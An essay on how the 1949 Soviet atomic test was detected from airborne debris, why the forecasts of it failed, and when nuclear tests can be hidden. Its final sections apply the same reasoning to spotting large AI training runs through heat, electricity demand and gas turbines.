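The analysts expected delay mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's rich ore, some of which was more than half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment such as vacuum pumps, and Steury thinks trust in these controls helped push the forecast to 1953.

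The figures for Soviet ore came from prewar geological surveys. Western analysts had no direct evidence of the deposits in the Urals that the Soviets were mining by 1946. The July 1949 estimate put the annual Soviet supply at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide, with 470 to 700 tons coming from eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia and other countries, and only 100 to 150 tons from the Soviet Union itself.

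But even the low figures did not justify a delay of several years. In June 1947 the analysts estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide, containing about 436 tons of uranium. Lowenhaupt writes that a pair of large American-type reactors would need some 200 tons for their first loading, and that each ton of uranium was expected to yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. At that rate, a 6.2-kilogram core like the Nagasaki bomb's would take about 16 to 31 tons of uranium. The Soviets therefore had enough for a first bomb, though a shortage of ore could limit how many they built.

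In July 1948, Hillenkoetter told Truman that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than previously thought. He said the Soviets might therefore have up to 20 bombs by 1955 if they completed the first in 1953, or up to 50 if they completed it in 1950. The analysts did not change their estimate of the most probable date for the first bomb.

British intelligence also relied mainly on the uranium shortage, according to Steury, yet it forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951. Since the Americans started from the same shortage but forecast a date two and a half years later, they must also have had a low opinion of Soviet industry. General Groves thought Soviet industry could not give scientists the support they needed, and he predicted that a bomb would take 20 years, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Truman thought the Soviets would never build one.

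### The calcium from Bitterfeld

Uranium ore has to be refined into very pure metal before a reactor of this kind can use it. In June 1947 the analysts believed that the Soviets were making hardly any of this metal, despite already having good evidence to the contrary. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had reported in Berlin that the plant was making the Soviet Union 500 kilograms a day of metallic calcium, which is used to turn uranium compounds into metal.

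Calcium can strip the fluorine from a uranium compound and leave the metal behind:

UF₄ + 2 Ca → U + 2 CaF₂

The reaction needs about one ton of calcium for every three tons of uranium it produces. In January 1947 further reports put the Soviet requirement at 30 tons of calcium a month, enough in theory to produce 89 tons of uranium. Western analysts assumed about 60 tons, which allows for a third of the calcium being wasted. At that rate the Soviets could have made the 200 tons for those two reactors in less than four months.

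The intelligence officers looked for an innocent explanation. German industry had used calcium in radio valves and bearings, but it had never needed so much calcium at a purity that required distillation. American firms made only three to five tons a year for purposes other than atomic energy. (Steury gives this as total American production, but Lowenhaupt's account shows that it excludes sales to the atomic programme.) Atomic work needed pure calcium because traces of some elements, above all boron, absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor.

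The evidence kept improving. An agent with access to the factory's records supplied a document showing that three railway wagons of calcium had left for Elektrostal, a steel town near Moscow, on 26 July 1947. Western intelligence knew from intercepted letters that Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the German wartime project, was working there. By the end of the year an American laboratory had analysed samples of the calcium and found them pure enough for reactors.

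In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. But the known ore could not support such a large project, and they trusted the ore figures. The evidence still conflicted in mid-1949. The Soviets had enough distilled calcium for at least 1,500 tons of uranium, while the ore estimate allowed for 850 tons, or 1,320 at most.

The calcium showed how much uranium metal the Soviets could make, which undermined the main reason for expecting them to be slow. It did not show how far they had got with a bomb, so analysts could not have used it to predict a date.

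The Soviet specifications for calcium also hinted at the type of reactor. They were strict enough for a reactor that slows its neutrons with graphite, which needs purer uranium than one that uses heavy water. Lowenhaupt later found it odd that nobody had concluded the Soviets were building a graphite reactor. Americans used equally pure uranium in both types and assumed that the Soviets might do the same. According to Arneson, the committee had not heard even a poor rumour of suitable Soviet graphite, though it did not rule out a graphite reactor. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* confirms that the plutonium for Joe-1 came from a graphite reactor. The Soviets did have a heavy-water programme, but their first bomb did not depend on it.

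Some officers took the calcium seriously enough to plan sabotage. In 1948 British and American intelligence prepared to have their agent at Bitterfeld add to the calcium a form of boron that absorbs neutrons especially well. The factory then stopped distilling calcium for a year, the agent lost his nerve, and the Soviets exploded their bomb before anyone carried out the plan.

### What the spies contributed

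The Office of Reports and Estimates did not believe that spying on the American bomb project had helped the Soviets, and Steury finds that the office held this view until at least July 1950. At the October hearing, Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets could have stumbled on the best method without outside help. Hillenkoetter replied by praising Soviet science. A few months later, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

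Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, the bomb might have come between August 1950 and August 1951, after the earliest date that intelligence had thought possible but still about two to three years before the date it had thought most probable. Ignorance of the spies can therefore excuse the error that Hillenkoetter admitted to, but not most of the one that McMahon read out.

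### Who or what was to blame

Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter on 29 September of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", by which he meant the reliance on prewar geology. Lowenhaupt blames pride, since nobody had considered that the ore estimates might be too low. Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly scientists, felt safer with geological data than with reports from agents. He also notes that none of the office's roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 dealt only with the Soviet atomic project; Berlin and the Italian elections seemed more urgent.

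Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, finds failure at every stage, from collecting information to analysing it and passing it on. The Bitterfeld case does not fit the claim about collection well, because the collectors obtained detailed documents and physical samples there. But he is right elsewhere, since nobody could report from the reactor in the Urals, and after early 1947 the Soviets told the East Germans nothing more about the German scientists in the Soviet atomic project.

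A more accurate forecast was possible without secret sources. The Federation of American Scientists recalled in October 1949 that Irving Langmuir, a chemist at General Electric, had predicted in early 1946 that the Soviets would begin producing bombs in about three years. He had relied on his knowledge of the American effort and a visit to the Soviet Union in 1945. But with so many people guessing, someone was likely to come close, and officials in 1946 could not have known it would be Langmuir.

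### Why the watch began in time

Northrup and Rock write that the detection system was working two years before the earliest date it was expected to have anything to detect. That fits the chart in AFOAT-1's data centre, which gave 1951 as the earliest year. By the official estimate of mid-1950, the system was only about one year early.

The Air Force began its watch early partly because of Strauss's pressure and partly because of the same intelligence work that produced the poor estimates. Lowenhaupt says in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that the early tracking of German scientists encouraged the Air Force to start. The tracking showed that the Soviets were organising a serious project, which was enough to justify looking for a test even though the date was unknown.

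The decision also depended on which date the planners used. A network took two years to build, so they had to start by 1948 to have it ready for 1950, but could have waited until mid-1951 to have it ready for mid-1953. Lowenhaupt says elsewhere that the Air Force caught the debris "almost by happenstance", which understates the role of regular, planned flights.

### What the debris could not reveal

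The debris corrected only the estimated date of the first bomb and did not show how many more the Soviets had. In October the CIA inferred that at least one production reactor must have been running since about October 1948, and it saw some signs of a second.

This left a wide range of possible stockpiles. A reactor makes roughly a gram of plutonium for every megawatt-day of heat. In ten months at full power, a 100-megawatt reactor would make about 30 kilograms, enough for nearly five cores of the Nagasaki size. A 250-megawatt reactor like the American ones would make enough for twelve. Cooling and processing the fuel would reduce the number of cores available at any moment, but the dust from a single explosion would be the same for either reactor. Lowenhaupt writes that the Americans learned only in 1956 that the first reactor had a power of 100 megawatts.

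With so little information, the Air Force now made the opposite mistake and overestimated the Soviets. According to Burr, it judged in early October 1949 that they could drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States and fly home, using the Tu-4, a copy of the B-29. It thought they could reach targets further east on one-way flights. The Soviets did not produce bombs in quantity until 1953, the year the analysts had expected the first.

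The CIA's analysts had consistently argued that Soviet moves, however threatening, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, and Steury thinks later research has vindicated them. Chemical analysis could not show whether the bomb made an attack more likely. The CIA did not complete a longer analysis of that question until April 1950, and the intelligence agencies disagreed widely about it.

### The political consequences

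Joe-1 gave new urgency to the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses a fission bomb to set off the fusion of light nuclei. American physicists had discussed the idea during the war, but the government had not made it a priority. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, dates the pressure for this weapon to right after the detection.

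The Commission asked its scientific advisers whether it was making "all appropriate progress" for the nation's defence, and the General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October to answer. Oppenheimer, its chairman, had examined the evidence for Joe-1 as a member of the Bush panel. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he later testified that the members had been surprisingly unanimous against an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman nevertheless ordered work on the bomb to continue on 31 January 1950. The timing is strong evidence that Joe-1 forced the government to consider the programme that autumn. But the advisers fully accepted the detection and still opposed the programme, so the detection did not settle the decision by itself.

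The link to NSC 68 is more explicit. This report to the National Security Council, which Burr dates to 14 April 1950, called for a massive increase in military spending. Truman had commissioned the underlying review on the day of his hydrogen bomb decision, in light of the Soviet Union's probable atomic bombs and possible hydrogen bombs. Burr calls the loss of the American monopoly one of several stimuli for the report. Large increases in spending came only after North Korea invaded the South in June. Joe-1 may have contributed to the invasion as well, since Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support it.

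The CIA closed the Office of Reports and Estimates at the end of 1950. Steury calls the missed forecast the main specific complaint against the office. But it had also failed to foresee the Korean War, and investigators had criticised it before Joe-1.

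## When such a trace can and cannot be hidden

Soviet secrecy left American analysts almost four years out about the date of the first bomb, yet it could not keep the bomb's debris off an American filter. The debris was an uncontrollable emission: a signature that an activity produces by its nature, and that outsiders can collect without the owner's consent. A signature is uncontrollable only if six conditions hold, and all six held for Joe-1:

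1. The owner's goal requires the activity. The Soviets wanted a plutonium bomb they could rely on, and that meant exploding one.
2. The activity always produces the trace. Plutonium that splits leaves fission products, whatever the design of the bomb.
3. The owner cannot contain the trace, or cannot afford to. The Soviets exploded Joe-1 on a tower in the open, and nobody can call back a cloud.
4. The trace reaches places where outsiders may collect it. The wind carried the debris over the North Pacific, where American aircraft needed no Soviet permission to fly.
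5. The trace stands out from the background and identifies the activity. The filters normally held only natural dust, and the chemists found fission products of a single age on them.
6. Somebody is collecting at the time. Weather planes had flown the route between Alaska and Japan daily since April.

If any one of these conditions fails, the owner can keep the secret, at least from this method. If six conditions each hold 90% of the time, independently of one another, all six hold only about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

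### Bombs that need no test

The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without having exploded one like it. It was a gun-type bomb made of highly enriched uranium, which has a far higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium. The Los Alamos historian Carr (2020) writes in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* that the laboratory tested every component separately, and that experiments there had convinced the scientists the whole bomb would work. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* adds the practical reason that there was no uranium to spare for a trial.

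The same people did not trust their plutonium bomb in this way. Carr quotes Kenneth Bainbridge, the director of the Alamogordo test, who wrote in 1945 that nobody was content to try it first over enemy territory, where the enemy might recover the plutonium if it failed.

South Africa built a small arsenal without an acknowledged test. It made seven gun-type devices, though one was only for demonstration and another was never finished, according to *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020). Kelley examined the designs in 1993 for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The designers expected yields of 14 to 19 kilotons, close to that of Joe-1. Kelley writes that they chose the gun design partly because it did not need testing, and the government wanted to be able to deny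 that it had a bomb. The government admitted the programme in March 1993, after dismantling the weapons.

South Africa still prepared to test. It drilled two shafts in the Kalahari Desert, 391 and 215 metres deep, and planned a rehearsal for 1977. The rehearsal would have used a core of depleted uranium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, because the country's enrichment plant had not yet made enough enriched uranium for a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* dates the planned rehearsal to August and the true test that was to follow to 1978, whereas Kelley puts the rehearsal in September. A Soviet satellite spotted the site in early July, according to Cohen and Burr in *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*. The Soviet Union told the United States, and South Africa abandoned the rehearsal.

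That rehearsal would have released no fission products, so a state can try out a gun-type bomb's mechanism, wiring and firing procedure without producing the trace. For a simple design, this may be all the testing it needs. The satellite found the preparations, which are easier to hide than an explosion. In May 1998 American analysts missed the signs that India was about to test, as Burr recounts, but seismic stations detected the explosions.

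The Soviets needed the 1949 test to be confident that their bomb would work. They had copied a design that had already worked at Alamogordo and Nagasaki, but they could not learn from a stolen drawing whether their own factories had made the plutonium, explosives and detonators well enough. A gun-type bomb would have avoided this problem, but Soviet plants did not yet produce highly enriched uranium in quantity. A government willing to accept more doubt could have kept an untested bomb in secret.

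### Explosions underground

In September 1957 the United States set off a bomb inside a mesa in Nevada, in a test called Rainier. A working group under the physicist Hans Bethe studied the results the next spring as part of a report on whether anyone could police a ban on testing. Lay (1958) passed on its findings in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*.

Rainier had a yield of 1.7 kilotons and lay 800 feet (240 metres) from the nearest surface. The engineers had blocked the access tunnel only 200 feet from the bomb. The explosion produced the usual debris, but all of it stayed inside a mountain that belonged to the American government. Afterwards nobody could detect radioactivity above the natural background on top of the mesa or in the open part of the tunnel. When drillers reached the site of the explosion, they found the solid fission products in a shell a few feet thick and 55 feet (17 metres)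 from the centre.

Two of the group's members, Bethe and Harold Brown, gave a rule for the depth needed to contain an explosion:

d = 400 × W^0.3

where d is the depth in feet and W the yield in kilotons. For Joe-1's 22 kilotons this gives about 1,000 feet (310 metres). South Africa's deeper shaft would have been enough for the largest yield its designers expected, and the shallower one would not.

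Burying a nuclear test does not always contain its gas and dust. In December 1970, the United States carried out a test in Nevada called Baneberry, with a yield of about 10 kilotons. The device was buried some 900 feet down, a hundred feet deeper than the rule requires, but gas and dust still escaped through a fissure and rose about three kilometres into the air. A state that relied on burial to keep a test secret would run some risk of a similar leak.

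By 1958, cost was no longer much of an obstacle to hiding a test. Bethe and Brown expected underground tests to be cheaper than tests on towers and balloons, and secrecy to add no more than a few million dollars to each. They also thought experimenters could measure a bomb's performance about as well below ground as above it, but were less sure about chemical samples.

An underground explosion still shakes the ground, but a tremor is poor evidence of a bomb. The group thought that the seismographs of 1958 would detect nearly any underground explosion of 10 kilotons or more in the Soviet Union. The country also had about 140 equally strong earthquakes a year, however, and analysts could recognise only half of them as natural, which left 70 suspicious events. To prove that one of them was a bomb, inspectors would have to go to the site and drill for debris.

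Seismographs could locate the source to within about five miles, leaving a circle of some 200 square kilometres to search. Seen from above, the shell of debris from Rainier would cover about one part in 230,000 of that area. Inspectors would look for roads, vehicle tracks and a covered tunnel entrance to decide where to drill. But they would need Soviet consent to do any of this, which the Americans had not needed in 1949 because the debris had drifted to them.

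### Debris that passes the collectors by

Even in the open air, debris does not always reach a filter. By early 1958 the Americans knew of 48 Soviet tests, according to the report that Lay circulated. Filters alone had detected five of them, all under 20 kilotons. Four others, with yields from 20 to 45 kilotons, had left no detectable debris. Two of these four were probably explosions below the surface, since seismographs registered them and rarely registered such small bombs above ground. The other two were both larger than Joe-1.

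Patrol aircraft could miss a small bomb exploded at high altitude because its debris could be above the height at which they flew. The Americans exploded a 3-kiloton bomb at 37,000 feet (11 kilometres) and looked for its debris near their own east coast. Aircraft between Bermuda and Washington found nothing at 10,000 and 20,000 feet, but another aircraft collected debris over Washington at 40,000. Oppenheimer had feared ten years earlier that a high explosion would leave nothing to collect.

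Distance mattered too, because the whole network was aimed at the Soviet Union. Britain tested bombs in Australia and told the Americans when and where. Even so, the Americans recorded no debris or tremor from any of twelve tests, and no sound from six. The working group thought that a bomb of several hundred kilotons, perhaps even a megaton, tested in the far south might go unnoticed.

Sampling aircraft also need bases. After China's first test, in October 1964, the United States asked Pakistan for standing permission to fly sampling missions from its air bases. President Ayub Khan refused, saying that his country could not risk making any more enemies. Burr also describes refrigerator-sized sampling units that American officials could run inside their embassies, with or without the host government's consent. The United States did not have this problem in the North Pacific in 1949, because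 it had bases at both ends of the route and open sea between them.

### Traces that identify too little

Even a trace that everyone can detect may leave its source in doubt. Dissolving reactor fuel releases krypton-85, a gas that has a half-life of about eleven years and reacts with almost nothing. By 1951, Burr writes, AFOAT-1 was measuring it in the air to estimate how much plutonium the Soviets had made, which the dust from Joe-1 could not show. But every country that dissolves reactor fuel releases the same gas. The Americans could subtract their own share and ask the British and Canadians for theirs, but the growth of the French programme later complicated the calculation.

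Bomb debris has the same weakness. The 1958 working group imagined a Soviet submarine exploding a bomb in the Marshall Islands, where the Americans tested their own bombs, and Moscow then accusing Washington of breaking a ban. The group thought scientists would find it extremely difficult to prove whose bomb it was.

In the best-known doubtful case, an American satellite, Vela 6911, detected a double flash somewhere over the South Atlantic or the Indian Ocean on 22 September 1979, and nobody has settled whether it came from a bomb. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its shock wave briefly becomes opaque and hides the fireball, then thins and lets the light through again.

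*New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) reports that a panel of scientists working for the CIA found the signal consistent with a nuclear explosion. The White House then appointed its own panel under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer. That panel thought another cause was more likely, such as sunlight reflected from fragments after a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite. One reason was that the satellite's two light sensors had given different readings. The readings should match for a flash on the distant earth, but might well differ for something a few metres away.

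Debris could have settled the matter, but the Air Force took several days to send aircraft, a performance that John Deutch, then a senior Energy Department official, later called "chillingly bad". The search found nothing. If there was a bomb, it was small and went off over a remote southern ocean, where the 1958 group had expected detection to be difficult.

The Naval Research Laboratory concluded from underwater sound that an explosion had probably taken place near the Prince Edward Islands, between South Africa and Antarctica, but its 300-page report was still secret in 2020. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018) examines records of iodine-131 in the thyroid glands of Australian sheep and argues that the sheep could have grazed under a plume of fallout from such an explosion. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so it must have come from recent fission,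 but reactors and hospitals also release it. An earlier companion article with the same main title (2017) argues against the meteoroid explanation because most fragments from an impact would have flown out of the sensors' view.

In 2019 Cohen and Burr brought together a dozen of the officials and scientists who had worked on the case, and the participants still disagreed. Richard Muller, a member of Ruina's panel, put the chance of a nuclear test "as close to zero as it gets". De Geer and Wright rejected his claim that false double flashes were common. Another participant, Jerry Mullins, recalled Ruina telling him in 1985 that his job had been to see whether anything other than a bomb could explain the signal. Muller said this was not the view of the rest of the panel. If Ruina saw his task that way, the panel's conclusion is weaker evidence against a test than it looks, because showing that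 something else could have caused the signal does not show that it probably did.

The flash, the sound and the iodine all point to roughly the same time and region, which makes a test the better explanation. President Carter came to believe that Israel had carried one out. But neither Israel nor South Africa has confirmed a test, and no laboratory has a sample to reanalyse, as several laboratories had in September 1949.

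### The same bomb in early 1947

If the Soviets had exploded the same bomb in February 1947, the wind would have carried the debris over the same ocean, but no aircraft with a filter would have been there. Eisenhower did not order monitoring until that September, and nobody tested the method at long range until the following spring.

Bombers, filter paper and Geiger tubes all existed two years before Joe-1, and the Air Force put together its 1948 trial in about three months. Invention & Technology's view that the technique was beyond the state of the art in 1947 therefore seems too strong. In early 1947 the Americans had no order to look and did not know that debris would form particles large enough to catch.

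The test would have been hard to identify afterwards. About 30 per cent of its cerium-144 from February 1947 would still have existed in June 1948, when the Navy took rainwater samples in the Virgin Islands. By then, however, fresh debris from three American bombs had fallen on top of it, and the two bombs the United States exploded in the Pacific in 1946 were another source of old cerium. At most, a careful chemist might have wondered why there was so much old cerium in the samples.

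In September 1949 the Soviet government took advantage of this gap in the record, perhaps without knowing it. Burr reads its reply to Truman as an attempt to suggest that the country had possessed the bomb since 1947. The Americans had other reasons to doubt this, but they had no air samples from 1947 to disprove it.

### What the Soviets knew, and what they could have done

Burr, relying on the historian David Holloway, writes that Truman's announcement probably stunned Stalin and his colleagues because they did not know that the Americans were watching for tests. Burr names Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviets, as the agent who told them about AFOAT-1's capabilities in 1949. Philby did not take up his post at the embassy in Washington until that autumn, so his information would have arrived too late to affect Joe-1.

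If the Soviets had known in time, none of their options for hiding the test would have been good. They could have tested underground, but nobody had ever tried that, and digging some 300 metres down would have delayed the test. Dropping the bomb from a great height might have carried much of the debris above the patrols, but an aircraft would have had to carry an untested weapon over Soviet territory. The cloud from a 22-kiloton explosion would also have been much harder to keep out of the lower air than the one from the 3-kiloton American shot.

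The Soviets could have waited for rain downwind to wash out most of the debris, but even a hundredth of it would have left enough on the filters to detect. They could not count on a gap between flights either, because the aircraft flew every day. Shooting one down over the sea would have drawn attention to whatever they were hiding.

The Soviets would have had a better chance of hiding the test by confusing the analysts. If they had deliberately released fission products from reactor fuel around the time of the test, the isotopes on the filters would no longer have shared a single date. The Americans might then have argued for months about whether there had been an accident. But they would still have known that something large had happened at a Soviet plutonium plant, and by the Bush panel's reasoning that would have mattered almost as much as a bomb.

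The second Soviet test suggests that the Soviets had no good way to hide a test in the open air. They exploded the bomb in September 1951, again above ground and at the same site, two years after learning how the Americans had detected the first. The American network detected this one too, and this time the acoustic stations placed it about 300 kilometres from its true position. The Soviets may also no longer have cared much about hiding their tests, since the American build-up they had hoped to avoid was already under way.

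### Reading a design from the dust

Each open-air test also gave the other side's scientists a sample of the weapon. By 1958, several American laboratories were examining Soviet debris for one to three months after a test, and a committee under Bethe used the results to work out the bomb's materials and arrangement.

Their greatest success came after the Soviet test of 12 August 1953, which the Americans called Joe-4. Four days earlier, the Soviet premier, Georgi Malenkov, had announced that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. The explosion released about 400 kilotons. Bethe later told the historian Richard Rhodes that his group had deduced the design from the debris alone. Ordinary explosives had compressed alternating layers of uranium and lithium deuteride, a compound whose heavy hydrogen can fuse. It was a single-stage device, with no separate fusion section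 for a fission bomb to set off.

In 1952 the Americans exploded a two-stage device of 10.4 megatons. The neutrons in the explosion were so dense that some uranium-238 nuclei absorbed 17 of them almost at once, then decayed in several steps into einsteinium-255 and fermium-255, isotopes of two previously unknown elements. Carey Sublette, a nuclear specialist quoted in Invention & Technology, explains that Joe-4's debris contained no such isotopes, so the Soviets had not yet found the two-stage method. The isotopes' absence is weaker evidence than their presence would have been, since a small sample might hold too few of these atoms to detect. The Soviets had a two-stage bomb by November 1955.

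Such deductions could also go wrong. In 1951, Burr notes, the first analysis of the second Soviet bomb missed the uranium-235 in it.

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Invention & Technology suggests, without giving a source, that the Soviets did not mind the ban because open-air tests had revealed too many of their secrets. The idea is plausible, and American officials had a similar worry about their own bombs. The 1958 report warned that an international monitoring system would need rules to stop foreign scientists from learning too much from American or British debris.

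Several facts count against secrecy as a main reason for the test ban. The Soviets didn't need a treaty to protect their designs, since they could have moved their tests underground at any time. Instead they set off more than a hundred bombs in 1961 and 1962, nearly all of them in the open air. The ban also protected American designs from Soviet chemists, so it gave neither side an obvious advantage. Public alarm about fallout was a strong motive unrelated to espionage. The wish to protect the secrets in the debris may have made the ban a little easier for Moscow to accept, but nobody has shown that it did more.

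The treaty still allowed underground tests, partly because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to check them. It banned the tests that outsiders had the best chance of detecting, and the United States later expanded its network to check that the other parties complied. From then on, the debris from Soviet tests normally stayed underground. The trace that revealed Joe-1 had been unavoidable only for an implosion bomb tested in the open air while a rival was collecting air samples.

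## What AI data centres emit: heat, power demand and visible construction

Training an AI model is also a physical activity. Developers start with a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers, and computers change those numbers gradually until the program's output fits the data. This computation is called a training run, and its compute is the number of individual additions and multiplications it takes. Large runs use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips sit in data centres, buildings that supply computers with electricity and remove their heat. The same chips can later run the finished model for users.

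Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a training run always produces heat, just as a fission bomb always produces fission products. But the electricity needed for each computing operation keeps falling, while a 22-kiloton bomb needs the same number of fissions no matter when it is built.

### The energy of a training run

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international control of AI, two of which would ban training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. Suppose a developer does a run of exactly this size on the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The run then takes

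10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹² seconds of chip time

and, at 1,400 joules a second,

2.5 × 10¹² × 1,400 = 3.5 × 10¹⁵ joules

A terawatt-hour is 3.6 × 10¹⁵ joules, so the run needs about one terawatt-hour. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs some 290,000 chips and about 400 megawatts. A gigawatt serves around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so this is the demand of about 400,000 homes. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the hardware behind AI.)

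The 1.4 kilowatts may be too low. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Adding the allowances for other equipment and cooling in Epoch AI's *Methodology* raises that to nearly 1.8 kilowatts each, so the run would need over 500 megawatts.

Newer chips need less power for the same computation. The operators of a large cluster of Nvidia's GB200 systems limited each chip to 1,020 watts, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026). Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment, based on the specifications of a GB200 system, and by 1.2 to include cooling and other overheads at the largest operators. Together, these factors raise the figure to about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia lists the chip's peak as about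 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. If the chip achieves a fifth of that peak, as the H100 in the example did, it performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

Meta reported that training its Llama 3.1 405B model, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and 30.8 million hours of H100 time, on up to 16,000 of these chips. That is an average of 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, close to the rate assumed above.

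| Run | Chip | Number of chips | Electricity | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations in 100 days | H100 | 290,000 | 0.97 TWh | 405 MW |
| 10²⁷ operations in 100 days | GB200 | 116,000 | 0.59 TWh | 250 MW |
| Llama 3.1 405B in 80 days | H100 | 16,000 | 0.043 TWh | 22 MW |
| Llama 3.1 405B in 80 days | GB200 | 5,500 | 0.023 TWh | 12 MW |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the work chips do per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued, a training run that needs 400 megawatts today would need only 10 in about eight years, and would leave a weaker trace each year for anyone trying to detect it. Developers have so far used better chips to train bigger models, though, and the largest sites have kept growing.

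### Waste heat

A site that uses 400 megawatts has to get rid of 400 megawatts of heat. Suppose it does so by blowing out air 10 °C warmer than the air it takes in. A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms, and warming a kilogram by one degree takes about 1,000 joules, so the fans must move

400,000,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1,000 × 10) ≈ 33,000 cubic metres a second

No owner can keep that much air inside a building, but its heat is hard to trace from a distance. Once the warm air has mixed with a thousand times its volume of outside air, it is only a hundredth of a degree warmer than its surroundings, and no instrument could identify the source of that difference. Debris from Joe-1 was still recognisable after crossing an ocean because ordinary air contains practically no barium-140, whereas it always contains plenty of heat.

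Observers therefore have to look at the site itself, with an infrared camera on a satellite, an aircraft or a drone. Even then the contrast with the surroundings can be modest, because full sunshine delivers about a kilowatt per square metre, or 400 megawatts over 40 hectares. The heat is easiest to detect where it leaves through a few small, very hot openings, such as the exhaust stacks of a gas turbine.

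### The turbines at Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre called Colossus 1 in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The company brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for enough power from the grid. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines because of their pollution, had the site photographed from the air in March 2025 and counted 35 turbines. In April it obtained thermal images to find out how many were in use. Nearly all were giving off a lot of heat, according to the NAACP, the civil rights organisation for which the Center was preparing a lawsuit.

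The images also allow a rough estimate of the site's power. Pallone (2026), a member of Congress, writes in a letter to Musk that an early count of 16 turbines implied a capacity of 105 megawatts. At that average size, 35 turbines could supply about 230 megawatts. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, writes in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* that the site was by then receiving 150 megawatts from the grid, and that about half of the operating turbines would keep running until a second substation was ready. Counting only turbines would have missed the grid supply, which was due to grow once the second substation was ready.

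For its next data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put 27 turbines on trailers across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The plant is largely hidden from public view, but in January 2026 the news organisation Floodlight flew a thermal drone over it. Experts who examined the footage found 15 turbines running without permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. Floodlight also obtained public records showing that 18 had run at some point since November. The whole array could produce nearly 500 megawatts, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. If the turbines are all the same size, 15 could produce at most about 280 megawatts.

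These observations are good evidence that the turbines were running, since heat in an exhaust stack is hard to explain otherwise. But turbines powering an aluminium smelter would have looked the same. Reporters knew what the electricity was for because the company had said so and had applied for permits. They could also fly a drone nearby, which a foreign intelligence service usually could not. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a government can refuse access to its airspace but can do little about satellites.

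### Electricity demand

The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated in November, lists three sites whose computing equipment alone can draw more: Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle (about 1,037 megawatts), Colossus 2 (946) and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas (824). The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

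A utility is very unlikely to overlook a customer this large. But a foreign government normally has no access to the utility's meters, so it would have to steal the data, recruit an informant or find the power lines from above. A data centre's owner may also bypass the utility. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that developers of the largest AI campuses proposed in 2025 intend to run their own off-grid power supply. A state could perhaps also use military reactors, since those on some aircraft carriers can supply up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity.

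Somebody who could read every electricity meter would still find many loads similar to an AI data centre's. Data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and many factories. Koopmanschap and Barten write that American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts, and that single mines reach 500 megawatts. Ordinary data centres could also be mistaken for AI ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and Uptime Institute has counted more than 350 campuses above 100 megawatts announced since early 2021.

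### Power swings during training

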